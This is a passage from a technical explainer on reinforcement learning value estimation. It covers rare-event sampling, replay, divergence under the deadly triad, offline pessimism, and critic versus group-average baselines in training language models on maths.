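The weighted targets have the same average as targets from the real environment. For example, if the simulator produces an accident on half of the rides on the ramp, each accident counts as a loss of 1,000 × 0.001/0.5 = 2, and the average loss from accidents is 1, which is correct. The standard deviation of this loss falls from about 32 to 1, so the same accuracy takes about one-thousandth as many rides.

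In this one-step case, the learner only multiplies a known probability by an observed loss. The method becomes useful when an event's consequences play out over many steps. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, combined the method with temporal-difference learning and let the learner adjust q to match how much the event contributes to each state's value.

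In small random environments where the event had a probability of 0.001, their learner was more accurate than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though the ordinary learner had 2,300 times as many steps of experience. They also evaluated a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten cities. Each link actually failed about once in four years, but the learner settled on simulating a failure about every 54 days. Ordinary learning reached the same estimate for the plan, but much more slowly.

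Their method requires the true probability of the rare event. If the developers believe that accidents are twice as common as they are, the estimated loss will be double the true loss, however long the simulation runs. The event must also be independent of the agent's current action, like a gust of wind. The ramp example meets this condition only if being on the ramp counts as a separate state, where the risk is the same whatever the robot does next. The method also evaluates a fixed policy, so improving the choice of action requires a further step.

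Corso and colleagues warn that a poor choice of simulated events can make the estimate more variable. If two kinds of accident are equally likely but the simulator produces many of one and almost none of the other, most estimates will be about half the true risk. They therefore train several sampling policies to cover different kinds of failure.

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to control the random parts of a simulator and corrected for its influence with similar weights. For a failure with a probability of about 4 in 1,000, their estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain counting. Measured in individual steps, the difference was smaller, about 9 to 1. Their method also bootstraps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from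 importance sampling.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a generative model will produce a rare output. They alter the model's parameters so that the output becomes common, then weight each sample by how likely it was under the original model. In their most easily verified tests, this method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The random variation comes from the model, so they don't need to know how likely events in the outside world are.

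A rare state is easier to handle than a rare outcome, because developers can start the agent there. If half the robot's practice trips began at the blocked entrance, 100 visits would take 200 trips instead of 100,000. Tabular Q-learning needs no weights to correct for the extra visits, because its target doesn't depend on how the agent reached the state. But developers must know which states to practise and be able to reproduce them accurately, and in driving nobody can list them all. Starting the agent on the ramp also doesn't change the odds of an accident there.

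### Replaying rare experience

Without a simulator, an agent can still learn more from the rare experience it has. Prioritized replay samples stored transitions more often if their temporal-difference errors are large. At the blocked entrance, replaying a single lift ride five times would correct the robot's ranking, so the robot would need about 20,000 trips instead of 100,000.

The method assumes that the event is already in memory and that its temporal-difference error shows how useful it is. The 61% of robots that have had no accident in 500 rides have no accident to replay. A large error may also be noise, and replaying accidents more often than they happen distorts the average. If accidents made up half the replayed ramp rides, the average target would fall from 9 to −490. To correct for this, the usual version of prioritized replay makes smaller updates for the transitions it repeats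 most.

Replaying some experiences more often has had limited benefits in experiments. In a harder task where the agent had to put objects into boxes, Chan and colleagues found that prioritized replay raised a Q-learning agent's success with rare objects from 36% to 44%. Strengthening the priorities made little difference. Lipton and colleagues tried replaying catastrophes more often and found no improvement over ordinary DQN.

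### Building a rare event from common steps

Bootstrapping can estimate the probability of a rare event even if the agent has never seen the whole sequence that leads to it. Suppose a run must pass through six stages in a row to reach a disaster, with a 1-in-10 chance of getting through each stage, and otherwise ends safely. The probability of disaster is then one in a million. Estimating that probability to within 10% by counting disasters takes about 100 million runs, according to Corso and colleagues' formula.

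A learner can instead estimate the chance of passing each stage and multiply the six results. If it can start at any stage, about 5,400 trials of each stage, or 32,400 in total, are enough for the same accuracy, and no trial has to run from the first stage to the disaster.

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for least-squares temporal-difference learning, which uses all the recorded transitions to build a set of Bellman equations and solves them together. In their main example, a process moves at random between neighbouring states but tends to get stuck in certain regions. The time needed to escape grows exponentially with n, the number of states, so averaging whole outcomes needs exponentially more data as n grows. The data needed for the bootstrapped estimate to reach a given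 relative accuracy grow no faster than about n³.

The proof assumes a table, a fixed policy and training data that start in every state reasonably often. It also assumes that likely transitions connect all the states and that long jumps between them are very unlikely. The assumption about starts is essential. When Cheng and Weare drew the starting states in proportion to how often the process visits them, the error again grew exponentially. With 80 states, the method usually failed to give any estimate. The six-stage example shows why. If every run begins at the first stage, only one in 100,000 reaches the sixth, so multiplying the six estimates again takes about 100 million runs.

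Solving the equations together is also much faster than updating one estimate at a time, as Q-learning does. Cheng and Weare note that ordinary online temporal-difference learning still converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. Bootstrapping also needs intermediate steps that are more common than the event. On the ramp, the accident happens in a single step, so the robot can learn its probability only by having accidents or from outside information.

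## Why neural networks can fail to correct their value errors

The delivery robot needed about 100,000 trips to correct its ranking at the blocked entrance, because its table entry for the lift there changed only when it rode the lift from that entrance. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so a ride from one entrance also changes the estimate for the other.

Suppose the robot estimates the lift's value as c + u at the usual entrance and c + b at the blocked one. At first c is 3 and u and b are 0, so both estimates are 3, as before. One ride at the usual entrance gives a temporal-difference error of 5. With a step size of 0.1, c and u each rise by 0.5. The estimate at the usual entrance rises to 4, and the one at the blocked entrance rises to 3.5 because it also uses c.

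After eight such rides, the estimate at the blocked entrance is above 5, so the robot prefers the lift there without ever having tried it. With ε = 0.1, this takes about 65 trips in total.

In general, when an agent makes a small update to its estimate for action a₁ in state s₁, its estimate for another state and action changes by about

αδ × ∇Q(s₁,a₁) · ∇Q(s₂,a₂)

Here ∇Q lists how much an estimate changes with each parameter, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The more two estimates depend on the same parameters in the same way, the more an update to one changes the other.

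Learning elsewhere can therefore remove an underestimate, but it can also make a harmless estimate harmful. If the lift at the blocked entrance were out of order and worth 0, the same eight rides would lead the robot to choose it. Trying it once would bring its estimate back below 5 but would also lower the estimate for the working lift by about 0.5.

### Estimates that grow without limit

If the agent also bootstraps, an update can move its own target. A standard example has two states, A and B. A always leads to B, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The agent estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w, so both estimates are correct when w = 0.

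Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. When the agent updates A, the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the current estimate is 1, so the temporal-difference error is 0.8 and w rises by 0.08. This also raises the estimate for B to 2.16 and the target for A to 1.944, so the next error is 0.864. Each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200.

This growth requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together, a combination that Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad.

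- With a table instead of a shared parameter, the estimate for B would stay at 2 and the estimate for A would settle at 1.8. Both would be wrong, but neither would grow.
- Without bootstrapping, the target for A would be the total reward the agent actually received, which is 0. Each update would shrink w by 10%.
- With on-policy data, the agent would also update B whenever it passed through. If the episode ends there with a reward of 0, that update multiplies w by 0.6. The two updates together multiply w by about 0.65 per episode, so both estimates approach 0.

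With small step sizes, w grows even if the data include B, as long as B supplies fewer than one in six updates. A target network doesn't prevent this growth. If the agent trains until the estimate for A matches its target, w becomes 1.8 times its value in the older copy, and it grows by the same factor each time the agent refreshes the copy.

Theory makes the same distinction for an agent that evaluates a fixed policy with a weighted sum of features. *Average-DICE* (2025) notes that temporal-difference learning converges on data from trajectories of the policy being evaluated, but is not guaranteed to converge on off-policy data. Researchers have made some off-policy methods converge, but a method can converge to the wrong values. *Heavy-Ball Q-Learning with Residual Weighting Correction* (2026) proposes a corrected form of Q-learning for weighted sums of features and notes that the values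 this method converges to generally need not equal Q∗.

### Corrective feedback with wrong targets

In the extreme case, value estimates diverge, but they can also stay finite and never become accurate, even when the agent collects its own data. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) investigates why. It uses the term "corrective feedback" for the process in which an agent tries actions it overrates and so corrects its estimates of their values.

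This process works in a bandit because the agent moves its estimate towards the reward it receives. With bootstrapping, the agent moves its estimate towards another estimate instead. If the robot's estimate for its best option at the entrance is too high, at 20, each walk through the hallway moves the hallway's estimate towards 18, although the true value is 7.2. The hallway's error grows with more walks until something corrects the estimate at the entrance.

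Kumar and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a run trained on true values, as in a bandit, with a run trained on bootstrapped targets in a small grid world. In each round, they checked whether the error had grown or shrunk in the states the agent visited most. With true values, the error shrank there until learning finished after about 25 rounds. With bootstrapped targets, it tended to grow there for long periods.

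Their explanation starts with a tree of seven states: a root, two states below it, and four leaves where the episode ends with a reward. In each state above the leaves, one action leads left and the other right. Every episode passes through the root, but an agent that chooses at random reaches any given leaf in only one of four episodes on average. Only the leaves give rewards, so the correct values have to come from them.

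In a table this only slows learning down, because a leaf's estimate stays correct once the agent has learned it. In Kumar and colleagues' tree, some states share parameters, which causes further trouble:

1. The agent updates the root often, using estimates for the states below that are still wrong.
2. These updates also change the estimates of other states, including some that were already correct.
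3. The states above then use the damaged estimates as targets.
4. The agent visits the leaves too rarely to repair the damage before it spreads again.

When Kumar and colleagues updated the leaves first and then worked upwards, the same tree needed only a few rounds, because nearly every target was already correct.

### An exponential bound and its weaknesses

Kumar and colleagues extend the example to a tree with H levels, in which only one action at one leaf earns a reward. Several of their theorem's assumptions favour the learner. The learner computes its estimates as weighted sums of features, and some choice of weights gets all the optimal values nearly right. It has access to every transition and, in each round, refits its estimates exactly to the new targets. Its only handicap is that each transition counts in proportion to how often the agent's current policy, or the mixture of its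 past policies, visits it.

According to the theorem, such a learner may need a number of rounds at least proportional to γ^(−H) to find the correct values, if it finds them at all. The stated reason is that the discounted visit frequency of the only rewarding action shrinks exponentially with H, so that action has almost no influence on the fit.

The bound from Kumar and colleagues becomes large only in trees that no agent could fully explore. They put it at around a billion rounds for γ = 0.99, a tree of 1,000 levels and at least a 1% chance of taking each action, but a binary tree that deep has about 10³⁰¹ states. A binary tree with 20 levels has about a million states, and γ^(−H) is then only 1.2.

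A step in the published proof is also doubtful. It assumes that the size of an inverse matrix is at most one divided by the size of the original matrix, but an inverse can be much larger. The same steps seem to apply to a learner that stores its values in a table. But if that learner refits the table exactly in each round, it finds the correct values in about H rounds, however unevenly it weights the states, as long as every weight is above zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

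### Failures with every transition available

A learner might fail because it never saw the right transitions. Kumar and colleagues ruled this out by giving the learner every transition in a set of small environments, mostly 16-by-16 grids, and changing only how much weight each transition had in training. A neural network with two hidden layers estimated the values. The environments were small enough to calculate Q∗ exactly.

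When training weighted transitions by how often the current policy visited them, the value error in one grid fell quickly at first, then levelled off well above zero. The network could represent the optimal values, so the problem lay in the training. Weighting transitions by the visits of all past policies, as a replay buffer does, avoided some of these plateaus but was unstable, and the error sometimes jumped when the agent was already close to optimal. In a grid with sparse rewards, the agent with a replay buffer hardly learned.

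These failures each come from a single grid, so they show that such failures can happen, but not how often. They also don't rule out every effect of missing data. A transition that the policy rarely visits was in the data, but it had so little weight that the network could fit it badly with almost no increase in the loss.

### Giving less weight to doubtful targets

The ideal remedy would train mainly on transitions with accurate targets. In the tree, that would mean the leaves first. Finding those transitions exactly requires knowing Q∗, so Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, DisCor, trains a second network to estimate how much error has built up behind each value:

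Δ(s,a) = |Q(s,a) − target| + γΔ(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action used in the target. Each transition then receives a weight proportional to

exp( −γΔ(s′,a′)/τ )

where τ sets how strongly the learner distrusts doubtful targets. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 10, a transition whose next state has an estimated error of 20 counts about 17% as much as one with no error there. A transition that ends the episode always has full weight, because its target contains no estimate.

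Prioritized replay can do the opposite, because a large temporal-difference error may come from a bad target. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, prioritized replay did poorly on six simulated robot-arm tasks. DisCor learned faster or succeeded more often than the unweighted method on most of them. When one agent learned ten such tasks together, DisCor's success rate was 50% higher than the unweighted method's. After 500,000 steps, DisCor was making progress on seven of the ten tasks, while the unweighted method was making progress on three.

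On standard simulated walking tasks, which existing methods already handled well, DisCor made little difference. It helped more when the experimenters added noise to the rewards. On the Atari game Breakout, DisCor scored 175 on its own and 47 when combined with three-step targets. Two remedies for errors in targets can therefore work badly together.

DisCor's weights depend on the second network's error estimates. That network also learns by bootstrapping, so its estimates can be wrong in the same rarely visited states. In the small environments, a version that used the true errors did better than DisCor. DisCor also can't supply experience that the agent never had, since it only reweights what the agent has already collected.

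### Two learners with the same experience

A year later, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) separated learning from acting more sharply in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked two kittens so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled their movement. Only the kitten in control developed normal vision.

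Ostrovski and colleagues trained two Double DQN agents side by side. Their networks differed only in their random starting parameters, and both trained on the same batches of experience in the same order. One agent, called active, chose all the actions that produced this experience. The other, called passive, acted only in tests, and the data from those tests was not used for training. Fujimoto and colleagues had earlier used a similar arrangement.

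Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally played far worse than the active agent, which had learned to play well from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated the values of some actions, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

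The difference arises because the data contain corrections for the active agent's mistakes but not for the passive agent's. If the active agent overrates an action, it takes that action, and both agents learn from the worse-than-expected result. If the passive agent overrates a different action, the active agent has no reason to take it.

### Bootstrapping, coverage and the network

Ostrovski and colleagues then tested three possible causes, mostly on four games. To test bootstrapping, they trained the passive agent on the targets that its twin had computed for itself. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to its twin, but it still played much worse in all but the easiest games.

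In a stricter test, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy learned from the data from its play. The copy's performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, even though it had started with a good policy and trained on data from that same policy.

The collapse also occurred when the copy used SARSA, and when it learned to predict the total rewards that followed each action, a method that uses neither bootstrapping nor a maximum. Its predictions became accurate for the recorded actions, but an agent with accurate predictions for those actions can still overestimate the value of one that rarely appears in the data. A single such overestimate can make a greedy agent choose badly.

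The results therefore pointed to gaps in the data as the cause, and several further tests supported this. When the active agent explored more, the passive agent did better relative to it. Making the game itself more random by sometimes repeating the previous action didn't help, since this adds no new choices to the data. A larger replay buffer mainly delayed the decline.

The clearest improvement came from training the passive agent partly on its own play. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the training data came from that play, and disappeared when half did.

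The network mattered too. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so its poor performance wasn't just due to too little training. When the agents shared every layer except the last, and only the active agent trained the shared layers, the passive agent played as well as the active one. In small control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap between the agents, while deeper ones tended to increase it. Ostrovski and colleagues suggested that deeper networks are more likely to treat different situations alike, but they didn't test this directly.

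The gap became much smaller, and in some games closed, when the passive network instead learned to copy its twin's estimates for every action, including those the twin hadn't taken. Those estimates supplied much of the information that the recorded actions lacked.

### Which cause matters more

Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but doesn't cause it. The two studies tested different learners, which may explain why this seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, who blamed wrong targets. Only Kumar and colleagues' agent could act on its mistakes. Its training also included every transition, while many of the actions the passive agent preferred were rare in its data.

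Both studies found that a network's value estimates are unreliable for states or actions that have little weight in its training data. In the tree, the harm depends on bootstrapping, because the agent copies the errors into the values of the states above. In the tandem experiment, the errors lead the agent directly to bad actions, so the harm occurs even with perfect targets. Gaps in the data can therefore be enough to ruin the play of an agent that learns only from data it didn't collect. The tandem experiment is weaker evidence against Kumar and colleagues for an agent that collects its own experience, because it didn't test whether wrong targets slow such an agent down.

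Overestimation alone doesn't explain the collapse either. Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimates values when it learns from its own play. Behaviour depends more on whether the errors change the ranking of actions, and whether the agent then observes the result.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience generated by that model. Across 31 tasks, passive agents again tended to do worse than the agents that had collected the data. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal, while the passive agent wandered into unfamiliar areas. Places along the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 37 for places along the passive agent's route.

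An agent of this type can go wrong because its model or its policy may be inaccurate. When Chen, Shi and colleagues gave the passive agents a model equivalent to the active agent's, the passive agents' performance still suffered, by varying amounts. Adding exploratory data helped, but recordings of expert play alone were not enough. With an adaptive schedule, new interaction amounting to 6% of the original dataset brought performance back to the active agent's level. This confirms the earlier finding that a modest amount of an agent's own experience can be enough.

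### Why learners use pessimistic estimates for fixed data

In some applications an agent can't collect any new data. A hospital, for example, may have records of past treatments but no permission to experiment on patients. Chen and colleagues name two basic problems in this setting: the records may cover too few situations and actions, and they may come from a policy very different from the one the agent should learn.

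Overestimates normally don't last as long as underestimates, because the agent tries the actions it overrates and learns from the results. An agent trained only on fixed data can't do this. If it overrates an action that the data hardly cover, it will choose that action after training, and no new result will correct the estimate. Many methods for fixed data therefore lower the estimates of poorly covered actions or keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data.

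The simplest version reverses the upper confidence bound. The learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each action's average and chooses the action with the highest result. Suppose the robot has to use old records to choose a route. The noise in each trip has a standard deviation of 4, and the penalty for a route with N recorded trips is 8/√N.

| Route | True value | Recorded trips | Recorded average | Average minus penalty |
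|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 5 | 400 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Lift | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Side door | 1 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

A learner that chooses the route with the highest average always uses the side door because of one lucky trip, and loses 7 points each time compared with the lift. The pessimistic learner takes the stairs and loses only 3.

Pessimism also comes with a guarantee. Let b(a) be the penalty for action a, and suppose every recorded average is within its penalty of the true value. The chosen action is then worth at least its average minus its penalty. This figure is at least as high as the corresponding one for the best action a∗, which is no more than 2b(a∗) below the best action's true value. Therefore,

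loss ≤ 2b(a∗)

The guaranteed limit on the loss depends on how well the records cover the best action, not on how well they cover the others. If the records contained 100 lift rides, the limit would be 1.6. With two rides, it is 11.3, which isn't useful because it is larger than any possible loss in this example.

A pessimistic learner, however, rejects good actions along with bad ones. The robot would need six recorded lift rides averaging 8 before it chose the lift. With only two, it takes the stairs on every trip, so it never records the other four or corrects its underestimate. If the robot could safely try the lift, optimism would lead it to discover the better route.

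Poor coverage is harder to define for a neural network, because the network may never receive exactly the same state twice. Ostrovski and colleagues noted that the theory behind these methods mostly covered tables and weighted sums of features, with few guarantees for neural networks.

*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tries to undo unnecessary pessimism. It compares each value estimate with an estimate of what the policy that produced the data achieves after the same action, and uses the difference to correct the training target. If the current estimate is lower, it is probably too pessimistic, since the optimal value can't be below what an existing policy achieves. A higher estimate is harder to interpret, because it may be an overestimate or the new policy may be better than the old one.

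### Large datasets and long tasks

If gaps in the data were the only problem, enough varied data should solve it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using datasets of up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual size. They chose four difficult simulated robot tasks, such as moving eight cubes into place and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. To remove other obstacles as far as they could, they gave the agents exact state information instead of images and generated the data with scripts that covered the relevant behaviour well.

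None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below full success as the data grew. Using a network with 591 million parameters, 35 times as many as the original, improved performance on some tasks, but not to full success. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, which suggests that the length and complexity of the tasks caused the failures.

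Park and colleagues isolated the effect of bootstrapping with a simulated combination lock, a row of states where, as in the earlier corridor, any wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They trained ordinary DQN and a version with 64-step targets on datasets with uniform coverage. As the row grew from 256 states to 4,096, ordinary DQN's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's, and its value errors were larger.

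This experiment uses no discounting, so errors don't fade as they pass back along the row. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, one-step targets could build up an error of about 41 over 4,096 states. With 64-step targets, covering the same distance takes only 64 updates, so the total would be 0.64.

These results, which missing data are unlikely to explain, support Kumar and colleagues' concern about wrong targets. They also complicate the conclusion of the tandem experiment, because even if bootstrapping only amplifies errors, it can amplify them enough to prevent success in a long task. Park and colleagues improved results by using longer targets and by splitting the policy's task into shorter parts. Splitting the task matters because choosing actions over a long task can itself be hard to learn, so bootstrapping doesn't account for the whole difficulty.

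Longer targets also include the effects of poor actions in the data. Two methods from 2026 are meant to limit this. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) use the fact that following the recorded actions for n steps and then acting optimally can't be better, on average, than acting optimally from the start. They keep the one-step target but add a penalty when the estimates violate this inequality.

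If the robot has recorded a lift ride worth 7.2 from the hallway, the method penalizes an estimate of 4.5 there because it violates the inequality. It does not penalize an estimate of 7.2 if the robot has recorded a climb worth 4.5. On a range of benchmarks, the method did better than both one-step and n-step learning and took about as long to run. When rewards are random, however, a lucky record can exceed the true value, so penalties of this kind could raise some estimates too far.

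Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, instead vary the length of the target. They report that states early in a task can have badly wrong values even when the temporal-difference errors used in training are small. Their method compares a recorded action with several alternatives from a policy trained to imitate the data. It extends the target through the recorded action only if the critic, the network that estimates action values, gives that action a value at least as high as the best alternative's. Otherwise it bootstraps after one step.

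On the combination lock, the method avoided the failures of both short and long targets, and it outperformed earlier ways of shortening long tasks on two sets of benchmarks. However, it still chooses the target length using the estimates it is meant to improve. If the critic's estimate for a good recorded action is too low, the method cuts the target short there and bootstraps from the same critic.

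## Value estimates in the training of language models

In the methods described so far, an agent learns action values and chooses mostly by comparing them. In reinforcement learning for language models, by contrast, the model itself is usually the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then samples a token. A critic, if there is one, estimates values during training but does not choose tokens.

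The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. For a maths problem, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it's correct and 0 if not. There are usually no other rewards and no discounting, so the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will go on to get it right.

The advantage of a token is its action value minus the state value, Q(s,a) − V(s). Training changes the model's parameters in proportion to

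sum over tokens of Â(s,a) × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here Â is the estimated advantage, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that raises the probability of the token the model wrote. A positive advantage makes that token more likely in the same situation, and a negative one makes it less likely. The simplest estimate is Â = R − V̂(s), where R is the final reward and V̂(s) is the critic's estimate, used as a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm with a critic, also limits how much one batch of answers can change a token's probability.

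### An error in the baseline

Suppose an unfinished answer has a true success chance of 0.1, but the critic rates it at 0.4. A rare success then gets an advantage of 0.6 instead of 0.9, and a failure gets −0.4 instead of −0.1. The model seems bound to learn too little from its successes, but on average the error makes no difference. For any baseline b(s) that doesn't depend on the token chosen,

E[ b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) ] = b(s) × sum over a of ∇π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

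The first step uses π ∇ log π = ∇π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1.

For example, suppose the next token is either A, which has a probability of 0.1 and always leads to success, or B, which always leads to failure. A single parameter shifts probability from B to A. The table shows how far one answer moves the parameter, before multiplying by the step size.

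| Baseline | After a success (10%) | After a failure (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.81 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| 0.4 | +0.54 | +0.04 | +0.09 |

With the higher baseline, each success favours A less, but each failure counts more heavily against B, and the two effects cancel.

The error does change the size of the advantages. If V is the true value, their average square is

E[ (R − b)² ] = V(1 − V) + (b − V)²

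In the example, this rises from 0.09 to 0.18. If ∇ log π is about the same size whatever the outcome, the variance of the update roughly doubles, and the model needs twice as many answers for an equally reliable update. This approximation is reasonable when one token has little influence on the result. It fails in the table, where the token alone determines the result and the wrong baseline makes the updates less variable.

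Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, caution that baseline errors may not cancel in a batch of limited size. They add that errors can change which updates PPO blocks, because its restriction depends on the sign of the advantage.

### An error in a bootstrapped target

A critic can also stand in for the final reward. The one-step estimate of the advantage is the temporal-difference error, r + V̂(s′) − V̂(s). The next state s′ contains the new token, so the error in V̂(s′) can differ from token to token. It shifts the average update by

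sum over a of ∇π(a|s) × e(s′)

The critic's error does not bias the average update if it is the same after every token, but otherwise it generally does. Suppose two equally likely tokens lead to success chances of 0.12 and 0.08, and the critic rates the resulting texts at 0.09 and 0.11. The first estimate is only 0.03 too low and the second only 0.03 too high, but training shifts probability towards the worse token, and a larger batch makes it do so more reliably. Unequal errors can also make a greedy policy choose the worse action.

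Most implementations mix one-step and longer estimates using a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V̂(s), with no bootstrapping. Below 1, the final reward has weight λᵏ in the advantage of a token k steps before the end. For λ = 0.95 and k = 1,000, that weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the critic.

A little bootstrapping may still help despite the bias it adds. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) mostly used λ = 1, but λ = 0.999888 earned clearly higher rewards on a set of reasoning puzzles. Over 8,192 tokens, that setting leaves the final reward about 40% of its weight. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) uses the opposite extreme, λ = 0.

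### Replacing the critic with a group average

Many developers have dropped the critic altogether. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline:

advantage of every token in answer i = Rᵢ − average reward of the group

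The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The average includes the answer's own reward, so it isn't strictly independent of that answer's tokens. Venkatraman and colleagues show that including this reward, rather than leaving it out, only multiplies the advantages by (K − 1)/K in a group of K answers.

One reason for the change is memory. A critic is typically a language model as large as the policy, which doubles the memory needed, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Critics are also hard to train. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues note in *GRPO-λ* (2025) that a critic has to learn a value for every token from a single reward at the end. It also starts out behind the policy, which is already competent from its earlier training.

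But a group average gives every step of an answer the same credit. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Every token in the correct answers gets an advantage of 0.75, and every token in the others gets −0.25. If an answer has ten sound steps and a mistake at the end, the sound steps are penalised as much as the mistake. Over many answers, sound steps still get a higher average advantage than mistakes, because they occur more often in correct answers, but learning this takes more data.

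The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is zero. If each answer has a 0.1 chance of being correct, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and if the chance is 0.01, 92% contain none.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared critics with group averages in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Critics generally did better when each update used few answers. Group averages tended to catch up as batches grew, because larger batches average out noise but not the bias that critics get from bootstrapping. In maths training with a 3-billion-parameter model, the group average overtook the most heavily bootstrapped critic at 1,024 answers per update, but only drew level with critics that bootstrapped less.

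On longer tasks, in which a model worked in a computer terminal, critics kept their advantage until the batch reached 2,048 answers, but Wei and colleagues did only one training run per setting on these tasks. Their critics also received information that the policy did not, so critics without it might perform worse.

### What critics get wrong

Researchers can test a critic's estimate for an unfinished answer against a reference value, which they get by having the model complete the answer many times and counting the successes. This takes too much computation for routine training, but several studies from 2026 used it to find faults in ordinary critics. Most of these studies are preprints, and nearly all the evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models working on maths. Each study also proposes its own remedy, so the researchers had an interest in showing that ordinary critics fail.

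*Start Classifying* (2026) found that critics overrate answers that are likely to fail. The experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 64 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition. The average advantage was −0.597 for failures and +0.227 for successes. With the paper's own critic, the averages were about −0.46 and +0.46.

An accurate critic's advantages average zero over all answers, so the average advantages of successful and failed answers should be equal in size only if half the answers succeed. Equal sizes alone therefore don't show that a critic is accurate. A direct comparison of the critics' errors is better evidence. On unfinished answers with a true success chance below 0.5, estimated from 256 continuations each, the ordinary critic had a Brier score, which measures squared error in predicted probabilities, of 0.296, and the new critic had a score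 of 0.121.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Hista and Numca*, an ICML paper, that critics degenerate into a group average. They froze a policy based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained a critic on its answers, and tested the critic on about 5,000 unfinished answers to some 1,000 problems. On average, the group average was off by 0.164, while the critic was off by 0.161 on new data and 0.152 on its training data. Most of the critic's estimates were close to the group average.

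Each reference value came from only 20 continuations. When the true chance of success is one half, it is off by about 0.09 on average. Much of the measured error may therefore be noise in the reference values, which no critic could remove.

Li, Yan and colleagues studied how the chance of success changes within a single answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and estimated values at 19 points in each of 64 answers, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The true chance of success often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate hardly changed. This "value flattening", as they call it, also occurred in a simple maze game and grew worse as the maze got larger.

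They suggest two causes. The first is that the critic's target at every token is the same final reward R. If vₜ is the estimate at token t and v̄ is the average over all T tokens, the training loss splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part penalises any variation within the answer. For a correct answer, estimates of 0.2 and then 0.8 give a loss of 0.34, while 0.5 at both points gives 0.25. Across all possible answers, the true values have the lowest expected loss, so this penalty can explain flat estimates only when data or training is limited. The second cause of flat estimates is that neighbouring states share almost all their text, so updating one estimate moves the other in much the same way.

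Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, checked whether a critic's estimate at least moves in the same direction as the chance of success. In one answer, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0, then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Overall, the critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than a coin flip. This supports the finding of flattening, but it isn't independent evidence, because the two papers share six authors.

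The first three findings could describe much the same fault. A critic that gives every unfinished answer roughly the average value for its problem will have flat estimates and overrate answers that have already gone wrong. It should also underrate answers that are going well. *Start Classifying* found the largest difference between its critics where success was unlikely, so a tendency towards the average may not be the whole explanation.

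### Proposed remedies

*Start Classifying* leaves the policy's training unchanged but trains the critic as a classifier. The critic predicts a probability distribution over 101 narrow ranges of value, and the average of that distribution serves as the baseline. Its training target is a smooth bump around the observed return. Classification alone didn't improve the results, since a critic with only two classes, success and failure, averaged 15.50 across five competitions, slightly below the ordinary critic's 15.88. The smoothed version averaged 18.74.

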